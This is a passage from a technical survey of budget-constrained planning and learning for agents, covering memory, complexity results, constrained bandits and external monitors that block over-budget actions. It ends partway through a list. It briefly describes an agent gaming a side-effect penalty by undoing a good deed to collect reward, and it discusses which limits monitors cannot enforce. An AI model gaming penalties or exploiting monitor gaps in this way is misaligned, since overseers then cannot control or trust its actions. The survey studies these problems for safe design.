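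- From the second, u leads to the goal and v to a checkpoint, and the agent can never leave either.

From the first starting point, the best policy is to repeat v until the agent has visited the checkpoint and then choose u, which achieves both aims with certainty. This requires one bit of memory, to record whether the agent has visited the checkpoint. From the second, the agent has to choose at random, taking u with probability 0.2. Overall, it reaches the goal in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 per cent of runs and a checkpoint in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90 per cent.

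The bit helps less here than it seems to, because taking longer carries no penalty. An agent without it could choose u with probability 1/1,000 on each visit to the first starting point. It would then see the checkpoint before the goal in about 99 per cent of those runs, and could reach the goal in 59.5 per cent of all runs. But it would average about 1,000 decisions at that starting point per run, compared with 11 for the agent with the bit, and this difference would matter if there were a deadline.

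In general, Xuan and Wang track each formula with a finite automaton and add both automata to the state. They prove that an optimal policy needs only three modes. Until the agent has satisfied either formula, it follows a mixed policy that may randomise. After satisfying one, it maximises the probability of satisfying the other. This switch is safe because later events cannot undo the formula already satisfied. For the first mode, they match visit frequencies, much as in the earlier proof for average budgets, and use a linear program to find the best frequencies.

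They tested this on a grid of 20 cells, some of them traps. The agent's goal was to visit A and then B, and its constraint was to visit C. The two automata had three and two states. The best policies randomised in only one cell, and each linear program took about two milliseconds. No policy could reach C in more than about 64 per cent of runs, so the problem had no solution for thresholds above that.

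### The coarsest summary that works

The bit, the automaton and the target pair each come from a separate argument about a particular kind of limit. Haskell's recipe for merging histories, described earlier for people whose preferences depend on their past, is more general. Exactly one rule converts the reachable states of any other memory that supports step-by-step evaluation into the states of the memory that the recipe produces. For example, a planner who stores every receipt when only total spending matters can work out the total from the receipts.

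The recipe assumes *dynamic consistency*, which means that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible next state, it must be at least as good now. Haviv's average cap violates this assumption. At y, option b is better than a, and the plans with a and b are identical in the other half of runs, yet from x the plan with b is unacceptable.

A better record of the agent's past would not fix this, because the reason for choosing a depends on runs that went elsewhere. A planner can instead pass that information to the agent as a penalty on bad states or a stricter cap at y. The penalty or cap is still a kind of memory, but it comes from the plan for all runs rather than the log of one.

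### Side effects and the world without the agent

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have studied limits on an agent's side effects. These limits also depend on events that did not happen, because measuring an effect requires a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, examined three baselines: the starting state, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. They penalised the difference between the actual state and the baseline, but a designer could also cap it.

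Suppose an agent works in a shared folder for 20 hours, and the measure is the number of files that differ from the baseline. The table gives the highest value for three patterns of behaviour.

| Measure | Agent alters five new files every hour | Agent alters five files, restores them the next hour, and repeats | Agent does nothing while colleagues alter 30 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the starting state | 100 | 5 | 30 |
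| Difference from inaction since the start | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference from inaction in the latest hour | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of the hourly differences | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is held responsible for changes its colleagues make, which gives it a reason to reverse them. Krakovna et al. call such reversals interference. Comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start avoids this problem, but the agent has to estimate that other state. If nothing is random, it can do so from the starting state and the elapsed time. Otherwise, it also needs a record of the chance events that would have occurred anyway.

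This second baseline doesn't count any effect that the agent has since reversed, which can be a fault. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescue counts as a deviation. After collecting the reward, the agent can remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt.

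Comparing with inaction at the latest step removes that incentive. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so putting it back counts as a new effect. To catch effects that appear only later, Krakovna and colleagues also compare how the world would develop after acting and after not acting, if the agent did nothing from then on.

However, the baseline now includes everything the agent did before the latest step. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

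A cap on the stepwise difference therefore needs no memory beyond the current state, and has the same weakness as any per-step cap. The agent in the table's first column can alter 100 files without exceeding a cap of five. Capping the sum of the hourly differences would stop the agent after the first hour, but repairs to its own mistakes would also count toward the total.

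## Proofs about difficulty: how hard it is to compute a plan within budget

Adding the running total to the state gives an agent the information it needs to stay within a budget, but it can make the planning problem too large to solve. A 10-dollar budget counted in cents has 1,001 levels, from 0 to 1,000. Two such budgets have about a million combinations of levels, so a model with 1,000 states grows to about a billion states. Counting in units of ten cents would cut the combinations to 10,201, but the planner would have to round every cost up and leave some of the budget unused.

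### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory compares an algorithm's running time with the length of its input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The results below use five classes of yes-or-no problems:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains those where an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an *NP-complete* problem is also in NP itself.
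- **PP** contains those for which some polynomial-time algorithm that tosses coins answers "yes" with probability at least one half exactly when "yes" is correct.
- **PSPACE** contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.
- **EXP** contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

Each class contains the ones above it. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in November 2026, but P ≠ NP itself is still a conjecture. If it is true, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NP-hard problem.

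### Choosing what to buy

The *knapsack problem* asks which items to pack when each has a value and a weight and the bag can carry only so much. It is NP-hard, and it is also a budget problem. Suppose the office agent has 10 dollars and receives three offers in turn:

| Offer | Price | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

The Markov decision process for this example has one state, two actions (buy and skip) and three steps. The reward for buying an item is its value, and the cost is its price. A plan without randomisation is a choice of items, and it stays within the hard budget exactly when those items fit in the bag. The best plan is to buy B and C for 10 dollars, which earns 13. An agent that starts with the item that has the best value per dollar buys A, can then afford nothing else, and earns 9.

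Any knapsack problem can be translated in this way, so a fast planner for hard budgets would also solve knapsack problems quickly. Allowing randomised plans doesn't make the problem easier, because under a hard budget some plan without randomness is always at least as good. McMahan and Zhu conclude that planning with a hard budget is NP-complete even with one state, two actions, and known, whole-number costs and rewards.

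The same example is easy to solve if the budget limits only average spending. The agent always buys A and buys B with probability 0.8. This plan earns 14.6 and costs 10 dollars on average, although the agent spends 11 dollars in four runs out of five. If the agent may not randomise, the example becomes a knapsack problem again.

### Two budgets with no free option

With two hard budgets, it can be difficult to find any safe plan, let alone the best one. Suppose an agent has to run four jobs that cost 3, 5, 6 and 8 dollars, and it can charge each job to either of two accounts holding 11 dollars each. The jobs cost 22 dollars in total, so the agent has to charge exactly 11 dollars to each account, with 3 and 8 on one and 5 and 6 on the other. If the last job costs 10 dollars instead and each account holds 12, no split stays within both budgets.

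The *partition problem* is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and it is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that finding a plan within two or more hard budgets is also NP-hard. Accepting even a small fraction of the best reward doesn't make the problem easier, because the planner must still find a plan within every budget.

The proof assumes that every option uses some of the budget. An agent that can always idle without using any budget has at least one safe plan, though that plan may earn no reward.

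### Prices with few digits

The difficulty depends on the number of different totals, which can be much smaller than the number of plans. The three offers allow eight sets of purchases, but only four totals are within budget: 0, 5, 6 and 10 dollars. With whole-dollar prices and a 10-dollar budget, there are at most 11 such totals, even with 1,000 offers.

Haase and Kiefer describe the resulting algorithm as *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the budget B but not in the number of digits in B. Planning is therefore easy for a budget of 25 searches but may be infeasible for a budget with 30 digits.

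For McMahan and Zhu's planner, which lists the reachable totals, the running time is proportional to the largest number of totals possible at any one step. If every cost has at most k binary digits and a run has n steps, that number is at most

n × 2ᵏ⁺¹

For 100 steps and 8-digit binary costs, this allows at most 51,200 totals. Each extra digit doubles that bound, and adding a second budget squares it, so 51,200 becomes about 2.6 billion. Planning takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and k grows no faster than the logarithm of the model's size.

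McMahan and Zhu point out that real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so their planner technically runs in polynomial time on them. This guarantee has little practical use if the costs use all 64 bits of a typical computer number, because 2⁶⁵ is about 3.7 × 10¹⁹.

### Allowing a small overshoot

A planner can also shorten the list of totals by rounding. To allow an overshoot of at most ε, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of ε/n, so over n steps the recorded total is at most ε below the true one. Because rounding down never overestimates a cost, every plan that stays within the budget also does so after rounding, and the plan the planner chooses earns at least as much as the best of them.

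In the earlier example of doubling prices, 30 offers produce more than a billion possible totals. If the agent may exceed its budget B by 10 per cent, the planner can count spending in units of B/300, which leaves at most 301 levels to track.

In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the exact method took about a minute for a 15-step problem with randomly chosen costs. The rounding method took 2 seconds for 100 steps with a permitted overshoot of 10 per cent, and at most 0.0008 seconds with an overshoot of 100 per cent. These tests measured only speed. Each step cost at most 1 and the budget for the rounding method was 100, so no plan could overspend. With the 100 per cent overshoot, the rounding formula also reduces every cost to zero.

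Another of their tests used budgets of 0.1 and 10, which could constrain the plan. It compared the rounding method with a stricter version that plans for a smaller budget, so that any overshoot stays within the real one. The two versions earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials, so the strict plans were close to the best possible.

The strict version has no such guarantee in general. In the three-offer example, an agent that, to stay safe, plans for a budget of 9 dollars can buy only one item, and its reward falls from 13 to 9.

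Refunds also make planning harder, because a single cost can then be far larger than the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that planning with refunds can be NP-hard even when a small overshoot is acceptable.

### The probability of staying within budget

When a budget has to hold with some minimum probability, even evaluating a given plan can be hard. Suppose the agent has no choices left and three bills of 6, 5 and 5 dollars may arrive, each independently with probability one half. We can find the probability that they total at most 10 dollars by counting the sets of bills that fit. Five of the eight possible sets do, so the probability is 62.5 per cent. With 100 bills, there are about 10³⁰ sets. If the budget had to hold with certainty, the plan would be much easier to check, since only the highest possible total would matter.

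Haase and Kiefer studied the question of whether the probability of staying within budget can reach a given threshold. The answer depends on whether the agent has decisions to make and whether a run can return to an earlier situation:

| | No returns | Returns possible |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions | PP-complete | In PSPACE |
| Decisions | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. For models with returns and decisions, the EXP-completeness result covers combinations of conditions, such as a total between 40 and 50 dollars. Because P and EXP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem for such combinations, even if P = NP. Haase and Kiefer leave open whether a plain cap is as hard.

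Decisions make the problem harder because the best action can depend on the total cost so far. In one of their examples, the budget is 5 and the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 3 and a gamble that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. After a first cost of 1, it should choose the certain cost, which brings the total to 4. After a first cost of 3, the certain cost would exceed the budget, so it should gamble. This strategy stays within budget in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent for an agent that ignores the first cost.

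To prove PSPACE-hardness, Haase and Kiefer start from a game in which two players take turns accepting or declining numbers. The first player wants the accepted numbers to add up to a target, and the second wants to prevent this. In the planning problem, the agent makes the first player's choices and chance determines the second player's.

A spending cap normally gives the agent no reason to accept any number, so the proof adds a small chance of finishing successfully at each step, proportional to the amount just spent. The agent fails if it reaches the end without finishing this way. It therefore does best by spending as close to its budget as possible without exceeding it. A planner that could find the agent's highest chance of success could also decide who wins the original game.

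The same research covers hard budgets in models where runs can loop. In these models, deciding whether an agent can be certain of earning at least U while spending at most C is EXP-complete. McMahan and Zhu's NP-complete example is easier partly because each offer appears once and nothing is random, so a list of purchases is enough to check a plan.

### Storing the reward still to earn

Rounding costs down risks an overspend. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, avoids this by rounding rewards instead. The planner asks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a required reward. For the three offers, the answers are:

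| Required reward | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 5 |
| 8 to 9 | 6 |
| 10 to 13 | 10 |
| 14 to 16 | 11 |
| 17 to 22 | 16 |

With 10 dollars, the highest affordable requirement is 13, which gives the same plan as before.

In a longer problem, the agent remembers the expected reward v it still has to earn, rather than the amount it has spent. When it takes an action a in state s, it assigns a new requirement v(s′) to every possible next state, such that

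r(s, a) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v

For example, if two next states are equally likely and the agent needs 10 more reward on average, the planner could require 10 from each state, or 20 from one and none from the other. Under a hard budget, it compares these options by their highest possible cost. Choosing the best combination is as hard as a knapsack problem, so the planner processes the next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums of required rewards.

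McMahan proves that, if the rewards are not too large, the scheme takes time polynomial in the size of the model and 1/ε to find a plan that satisfies the budget exactly and earns within ε of the best reward. If no reward is negative, a variant guarantees at least 1 − ε times the best reward. The scheme also works for an average budget when the agent is not allowed to randomise.

The guarantee is mainly theoretical because the time bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. For ten steps, ten states, two actions, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, before constant factors.

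The scheme needs a single lowest budget use for each required reward, which may not exist when there are two budgets. For example, a plan that spends $3 and sends 8 messages uses less money but more messages than one that spends $8 and sends 3, so neither is lower overall. No other scheme could give the same guarantee for two hard budgets in general unless P = NP, because such a scheme would solve the partition problem.

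When the limit is on the probability of overspending, the safer choice can depend on how much budget is left. In Haase and Kiefer's example, the certain cost is safer with 4 units left and the gamble is safer with 2, so the required reward alone doesn't determine which is better. Finding any policy that meets such a limit can also be NP-hard.

### Progress since 2024

A planner can handle these cases if it may slightly exceed the limits. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) gives each future state its own allowance, then rounds it. The method works for average budgets, hard budgets, limits on the probability of overspending, and combinations of these. The resulting plan earns at least as much reward as the best plan within the original limits. For example, if an agent may exceed 50 dollars in at most 5 per cent of runs and the permitted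 excess, ε, is 0.01, the plan exceeds 50.01 dollars in at most 6 per cent of runs.

The running time is polynomial when the number of limits is fixed and the costs are of moderate size. But in the time bound, each extra limit raises the exponent on the number of steps by six and the exponent on the number of states by four. McMahan also proves that if the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, finding a plan that nearly meets them all is NP-hard. A designer who adds a separate budget for every tool or customer could face this difficulty even if each budget has only a few levels.

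*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends hard budgets to several agents. Finding policies within budget is NP-hard even for two agents with directly opposed interests, but a polynomial-time approximation exists.

The same pattern appears in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents judged by the best of k attempts. Exact planning is hard because the plan depends on the agent's past rewards, which can add up to exponentially many totals, but approximate planning takes polynomial time.

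### What hardness means in practice

An NP-hardness proof rules out an algorithm that is fast and exact in every case, assuming P ≠ NP. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) makes this point about a related planning problem, which can still be solved. McMahan and Zhu suggest that worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic, and that studying typical or slightly perturbed cases could give better results.

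The office agent's 50-dollar budget, measured in cents, has 5,001 levels, which an ordinary computer can handle if the original model is small. In practice, several finely measured budgets are more likely to cause trouble than a single budget whose limit has many digits. For example, four 10-dollar budgets measured in cents have about 10¹² combinations of levels.

Staying within a budget can also be much easier than finding the best way to use it. If doing nothing has zero cost and no action has a negative cost, a monitor can enforce any number of hard budgets by blocking every action whose cost could exceed what remains in any budget. Each check takes one comparison per budget, however hard it is to compute the best plan.

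## Guarantees for agents that learn while they spend

The planners in the previous sections were given the possible costs of each action and the probability of each outcome. An agent without this information has to spend part of its budget to get it.

A budget on the learning process caps the agent's total spending while it learns, for example at 1,000 dollars over its first 500 questions. A budget on the finished policy caps spending on each later run, for example at 50 dollars per question. Meeting one budget does not guarantee meeting the other. An agent can stay within 1,000 dollars while learning and still end up with a policy that occasionally spends 300 dollars on one question, or it can overspend in training and end up with a policy that never exceeds 50 dollars.

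Most proofs about learning agents bound their *regret*, which is the expected reward of the best plan minus the reward the learner gets. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round tends to zero.

### Bandits with knapsacks

In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose quality it doesn't know. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, added budgets to this problem:

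1. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of m options.
2. It observes a reward and the amount used of each resource, all between 0 and 1.
3. The process stops after round T, or as soon as the total use of some resource exceeds its budget B.

Each option's results come from a fixed probability distribution, whatever the agent did before. Only the remaining budgets change.

The agent's benchmark is the best plan that could be made with knowledge of all the distributions, including how to adapt to the remaining budgets. It can earn much more than any single option. Suppose each search of one archive uses one unit of money, each search of another uses one message, and every search earns 1. With 100 units of each resource, an agent that always uses the same archive earns 100, while one that alternates earns 200. The agent therefore has to learn a good mixture of options instead of one good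 option.

One of Badanidiyuru and colleagues' algorithms keeps a price for each resource and adjusts it as the agent spends. In each round, it picks the option with the best value for money at those prices, using a high estimate of the option's reward and a low estimate of its costs. These estimates favour options the agent has rarely tried. If OPT is the best plan's expected reward, the regret is at most of order

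√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B)

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, again apart from such factors. With four options and a budget of 400, the second term is 10 per cent of OPT. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes a budget of 40,000, because the agent has to try each option many times to tell them apart.

### Pacing

The simplest way to make a budget B last for T rounds is to spend at the rate ρ = B/T. According to *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026), some fixed mixture of options is optimal when budgets apply only on average, and its expected use of each resource is at most B/T per round. But a plan whose expected spending stays within this rate can still exceed the total budget by chance.

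Lin, Yang and Mo (2026), in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, bounded this excess. Their setting is a website that decides which users to offer a discount, where users arrive independently and no offer costs more than c_max. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total spent by round s satisfies

total ≤ sρ + c_max √(2T ln(2/δ)) for every s up to T

For 10,000 rounds, a budget of 1,000, a maximum cost of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is

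√(2 × 10,000 × ln 40) ≈ 272

or 27 per cent of the budget. With 100 times as many rounds and 100 times the budget, the margin grows only tenfold, to 2.7 per cent.

The bound is conservative because it uses only the highest possible cost in a round. If each round independently costs 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation of the total is 30, and only about one run in 20 exceeds 1,050.

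Lin and colleagues then turn the average budget into a hard one. The agent follows its plan until the plan proposes an action that costs more than the remaining budget, and from then on it does nothing. It never exceeds B. In the example, with 95 per cent confidence, the cut-off comes no earlier than about round 7,270, so the agent misses at most the last 2,730 rounds. In general, the expected loss of reward is at most of order

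(r_max × c_max / ρ) √(T ln(2T))

where r_max is the most that one action can change the reward. For a fixed rate ρ, this is of order √T apart from the logarithm, so it becomes negligible compared with the total reward as T grows.

This is compatible with the earlier result that an average budget cannot stand in for a hard one, because a single step in McMahan and Zhu's example could use the whole budget. Here one action uses at most a thousandth of it, and random variation in spending largely averages out over thousands of independent rounds.

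An agent can also hold back a reserve. *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks* (2015) gives an algorithm that plans for a reduced budget so that the agent is unlikely to run out before the end. In the example, the agent would plan to spend 728 and typically leave about 272 unspent. A cut-off leaves less of the budget unspent, but a reserve is better if something important may come up in the final rounds.

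Lin and colleagues control a learning agent's spending in two ways. They set a price on spending that rises when the agent spends faster than ρ and falls when it spends more slowly, and they allow only actions whose cost fits within the remaining budget. The second control keeps the total within B even if the price or the agent's estimates are wrong, provided that the agent knows each action's cost in advance. In a simulation based on real job advertisement data, the agent had a budget of 600 for 6,000 users and spent 599.9. Without either control, it spent 2,729. The version that performed best doesn't meet the conditions of their regret theorem. A version that chooses actions as the theorem requires also stayed within budget but had about two and a half times as much regret.

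An agent whose spending is paced only on average can still spend most of its budget early. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) requires the total after t rounds to be at most ct for every t, where c is the permitted rate. Unspent allowance carries over, as in a token bucket without a ceiling. An agent can meet this limit by running an ordinary algorithm and skipping any action that might exceed the limit. But in simulations this sometimes led to more regret than taking the limit into account when choosing actions, because the agent stayed close to the limit and had to skip many rounds.

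### One budget for many runs, or one for each

A bandit's options don't depend on the agent's situation. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, extend the idea to Markov decision processes whose probabilities the agent doesn't know. The agent has a total budget B for K runs. It plans each run with a model estimated from its experience so far, and aims for an average cost of

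(1 − ε)B/K

The reduction ε allows for errors in the model. If those errors could add 200 dollars to spending and the budget B is 1,000 dollars, the agent plans to spend 800. With high probability, it then stays within B over the whole learning process. The possible excess grows roughly with √K, so the method needs a budget much larger than that excess.

This budget limits spending over the course of learning, but a single run can still be expensive, because the policy for each run ignores the money already spent in that run and is only meant to keep the average cost down. Brantley and colleagues warn that an agent learning by trial and error will inevitably break some constraints. They consider this acceptable for a car that occasionally runs out of fuel, but for drug recommendations they suggest a careful review and perhaps collecting some data in advance.

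Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, give the agent a fresh budget for each run and end the run when its cost exceeds that budget. One of their examples shows why learning to keep an average budget isn't enough. The budget is 0.5, and the agent has two options:

- The safe option always costs 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5.
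- The risky option costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads to a reward of 0.8, unless the run has already ended.

The risky option's average cost is 0.5, so an agent with a budget on average cost learns to choose it every time. But half of those runs end before the agent reaches the reward, so its average reward is 0.4. That is 0.1 less per run than the safe option gives, however long the agent learns.

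As in planning with a hard budget, the agent generally needs its remaining budget in the state. If it had to learn separately about each of the 5,001 levels of a 50-dollar budget counted in cents, the regret bound would grow by a factor of about √5,001, or 71. Chen and colleagues avoid this because the price of an archive search doesn't depend on how much money the agent has left. One search therefore provides information about all 5,001 levels. Their regret bound is of order

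√(dHSAT)

apart from logarithmic factors, for d budgets, H steps per run, S original states, A actions and T steps in total. The size of the budget affects only the logarithms. Remembering the budget thus adds little to what the agent has to learn, although planning is still as slow as the previous section described.

The proof requires every cost to be a multiple of some fixed unit. Otherwise, a tiny error in estimating costs can change which action appears best. Suppose an agent has b left in its budget and can choose between three actions that cost b − ε, b and b + ε, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. It should choose the second, but to know this it must tell the three costs apart, however small ε is. Allowing the agent to overspend slightly removes this difficulty.

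### What an agent keeps when it overspends

Ending a run when the budget is gone may not discourage overspending. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps the reward it earned before the violation, which gives it a reason to take unsafe actions.

The two-step problem from the section on optimal plans, where each action earns 1 and may use up the whole budget of 1, shows the effect. Acting twice overspends in a quarter of runs, while acting again only if the first action was free never does. The average rewards of these two plans depend on what happens after an overspend:

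| Consequence of overspending | Act twice | Act again only if the first action was free |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps everything it earned | 2 | 1.5 |
| It loses the reward for the action that broke the budget | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| It loses the reward for the whole run | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| It receives −1 for the whole run | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Only the last rule makes the safe plan strictly better. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) lists training rewards of these types, including one that gives zero to any run that exceeds its budget and a harsher one that gives −1. As discussed earlier, a fixed penalty can still be too small if the chance of overspending is low.

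Badanidiyuru and colleagues' process can either stop after the budget is exceeded or block any action that might exceed it, and they consider the choice a minor detail. Switching between the two rules changes each budget by at most one unit, which hardly affects regret when the budget is in the hundreds. For a safety limit, the choice matters whenever a single action can do serious damage, because stopping the agent after it exceeds the budget doesn't prevent the action that exceeded it.

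### When savings hide violations

Some limits apply to every round, such as a cap on the expected cost of each day's work. Let vₜ be the expected cost of the policy the agent uses in round t, and let b be the limit. Many proofs bound the signed sum

(v₁ − b) + … + (v_T − b)

A signed sum of violations allows *cancellation*, where savings in some rounds offset violations in others. If the limit is 50 dollars per round and the expected cost alternates between 60 and 40 dollars for 1,000 rounds, the signed sum is zero, although the expected cost exceeds the limit in 500 rounds.

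Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, instead add up only the excesses:

max(0, v₁ − b) + … + max(0, v_T − b)

In the example this sum is 5,000 dollars.

Methods that adjust a price over time are prone to cancellation, because the price falls during low-cost rounds and may be too low when a high-cost option becomes attractive. Pandit and colleagues calculate a new price each round from the agent's current estimates. The price is zero if the estimated cost is within the limit b. Otherwise it is the lowest price that brings the estimated cost down to b, capped at 2/ξ, where ξ is how far below the limit some policy can stay on average.

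Regret and the sum of excesses provably both grow roughly with √T if the agent's predictions of rewards and costs improve quickly enough. In simulations where an agent chose controllers for a small drone and for a building, the sum of excesses was six to nine times lower than with methods that adjust a penalty weight over time.

The guarantee applies to expected costs. If the limit is 50 dollars per round, a policy that costs 0 or 100 dollars with equal probability counts as having no violation, even though it costs twice the limit in about half the rounds. The basic version also averages over the situations the agent might face, such as different weather forecasts. A variant applies the limit to each situation separately.

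Letting rounds under the limit offset rounds over it is harmless when the limit applies to the total, as when a company with an annual budget saves money in March and spends it in April. It is a problem when each round affects a different person, because a patient who receives too much of a drug is not helped by another patient's low dose.

### Limits on the long-run average

Some agents run indefinitely and have to keep their average cost per step within a limit. When the limit must hold on every run, the agent can look for a policy that depends only on the current state, as Ross and Varadarajan showed in the 1989 work described earlier. But an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities still has to find such a policy while keeping its costs down.

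Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, proposed a method that adds the running excess z to the state. The excess starts at zero, rises by the cost of each step and falls by the allowance per step. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward,

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the excess after the step. The function Φ is zero when z is negative. For positive z it rises slowly at first, then more steeply, and finally in a straight line:

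Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) for z between 0 and W, and Λ(z − W/2) for z above W

with W = √T and Λ = 2/ξ, where ξ is again the slack some policy can achieve. With 10,000 steps and ξ = 0.1, W is 100 and Λ is 20. One more unit of excess then costs the agent nothing if it has savings to cover it, 2.1 if z is 10, and 20 if z is 100 or more.

Over a whole run, the adjustments cancel except for the last value of Φ, so the agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus a penalty for the final excess. Φ acts much like a Lagrange multiplier, but it is a fixed function of the enlarged state. Earlier methods kept changing the multiplier during learning, which changed the value of each state and weakened their bounds. The update of z is known in advance, so the agent has nothing extra to learn.

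Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret and the total excess are at most of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier methods with practical running times had bounds of order T^(2/3) or T^(3/4). For a million steps, these three powers are 1,000, 10,000 and about 32,000, before constants. The new method runs in polynomial time, but the bound on its running time grows as S²A × T^(5/2), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for ten states, two actions and a million steps.

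The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent can travel between all the states that it could keep returning to.
- It knows the rewards and costs, which involve no chance, and has to learn only the transition probabilities.
- Some policy stays below the limit by a known average amount ξ.
- Some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and its long-run averages are the same from every starting state.

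The first assumption rules out mistakes that trap the agent in a bad region. Haviv's example does not satisfy it, because half of all runs end in a region that breaks the limit.

A total excess of order √T is compatible with a limit on the long-run average, because the excess per step tends to zero. But the total may keep growing, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within a cumulative budget. It also allows earlier savings to cancel later overspending. Since Φ is zero whenever z is negative, an agent that has saved 1,000 units can spend them all in one burst without penalty.

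## Monitors outside the agent: what they can enforce, and bench tests

Most guarantees for learning agents limit average budget use and depend on what the agent has learned. A monitor can enforce a hard budget on every run, however badly the agent plans, because it can block an action before it happens. To do this, it must observe every action that counts toward the limit and have an upper bound on how much of the budget each one could use.

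### Limits that a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
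- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three are called *safety properties*. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A rule that nobody may wait more than an hour for a printer is also a safety property, but a rule that nobody may wait forever is not, because however long somebody has waited, the printer might still become free.

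Basin et al. (2012) note that rules about access that depend on a program's history fall into this class. Hard budgets and rate limits do too, but several other limits from earlier sections do not:

| Limit | Can a halting monitor enforce it exactly? | Stricter limit that it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Hard budget, sliding window, token bucket or balance limit | Yes | Not needed |
| Cap on the final total, with refunds | No, because a later refund may repair an overspend | The same cap at every moment |
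| Budget that holds on average or with some probability | No, because it depends on other runs | The same budget on every run |
| Long-run average in an endless run | No, because later savings can make up for any excess | A token bucket that refills at the permitted rate |

As Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but it may block harmless runs. In the earlier example, where runs cost 50 dollars on average, a monitor with a hard budget of 50 dollars per run would stop the 320-dollar run partway, even though the average budget allows it.

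Schneider's monitors can have a countably infinite number of states, so they can track even a balance limit. Monitors are also easy to combine. If one enforces a budget and another a message limit, an action that passes both satisfies both limits.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce some safety properties. For example, if an agent must report to its supervisor every hour, halting it when it fails to report doesn't produce the report.

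Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action without stopping the agent and insert an action on its behalf. With both powers, a monitor can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The journal version, *Edit automata* (2005), gives examples of rules that one type of monitor can enforce and another cannot.

For example, suppose the final total is capped at 50 dollars and the office agent has spent 49. It is about to buy a new subscription for 5 dollars and then cancel an old one for a refund of 6. A halting monitor must stop the purchase, because the run might end before the refund. A monitor with the extra powers can hold the purchase until the agent requests the cancellation, and then carry out both. This fails if the agent needs to see the new subscription before it will cancel the old one.

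For a hard budget, suppression saves work but doesn't extend what a monitor can enforce. An agent with 1 dollar left can't pay for another archive search, but it can still search the free index and write an answer. A monitor that halted the agent at the first refusal would waste the 49 dollars' worth of results it had already bought.

### Reserve, run, settle

A monitor can enforce a hard budget B with two numbers: the amount spent so far and the amount held for actions that are still running. For each proposed action, it follows four steps:

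1. **Bound.** Work out u, the most that the action could cost.
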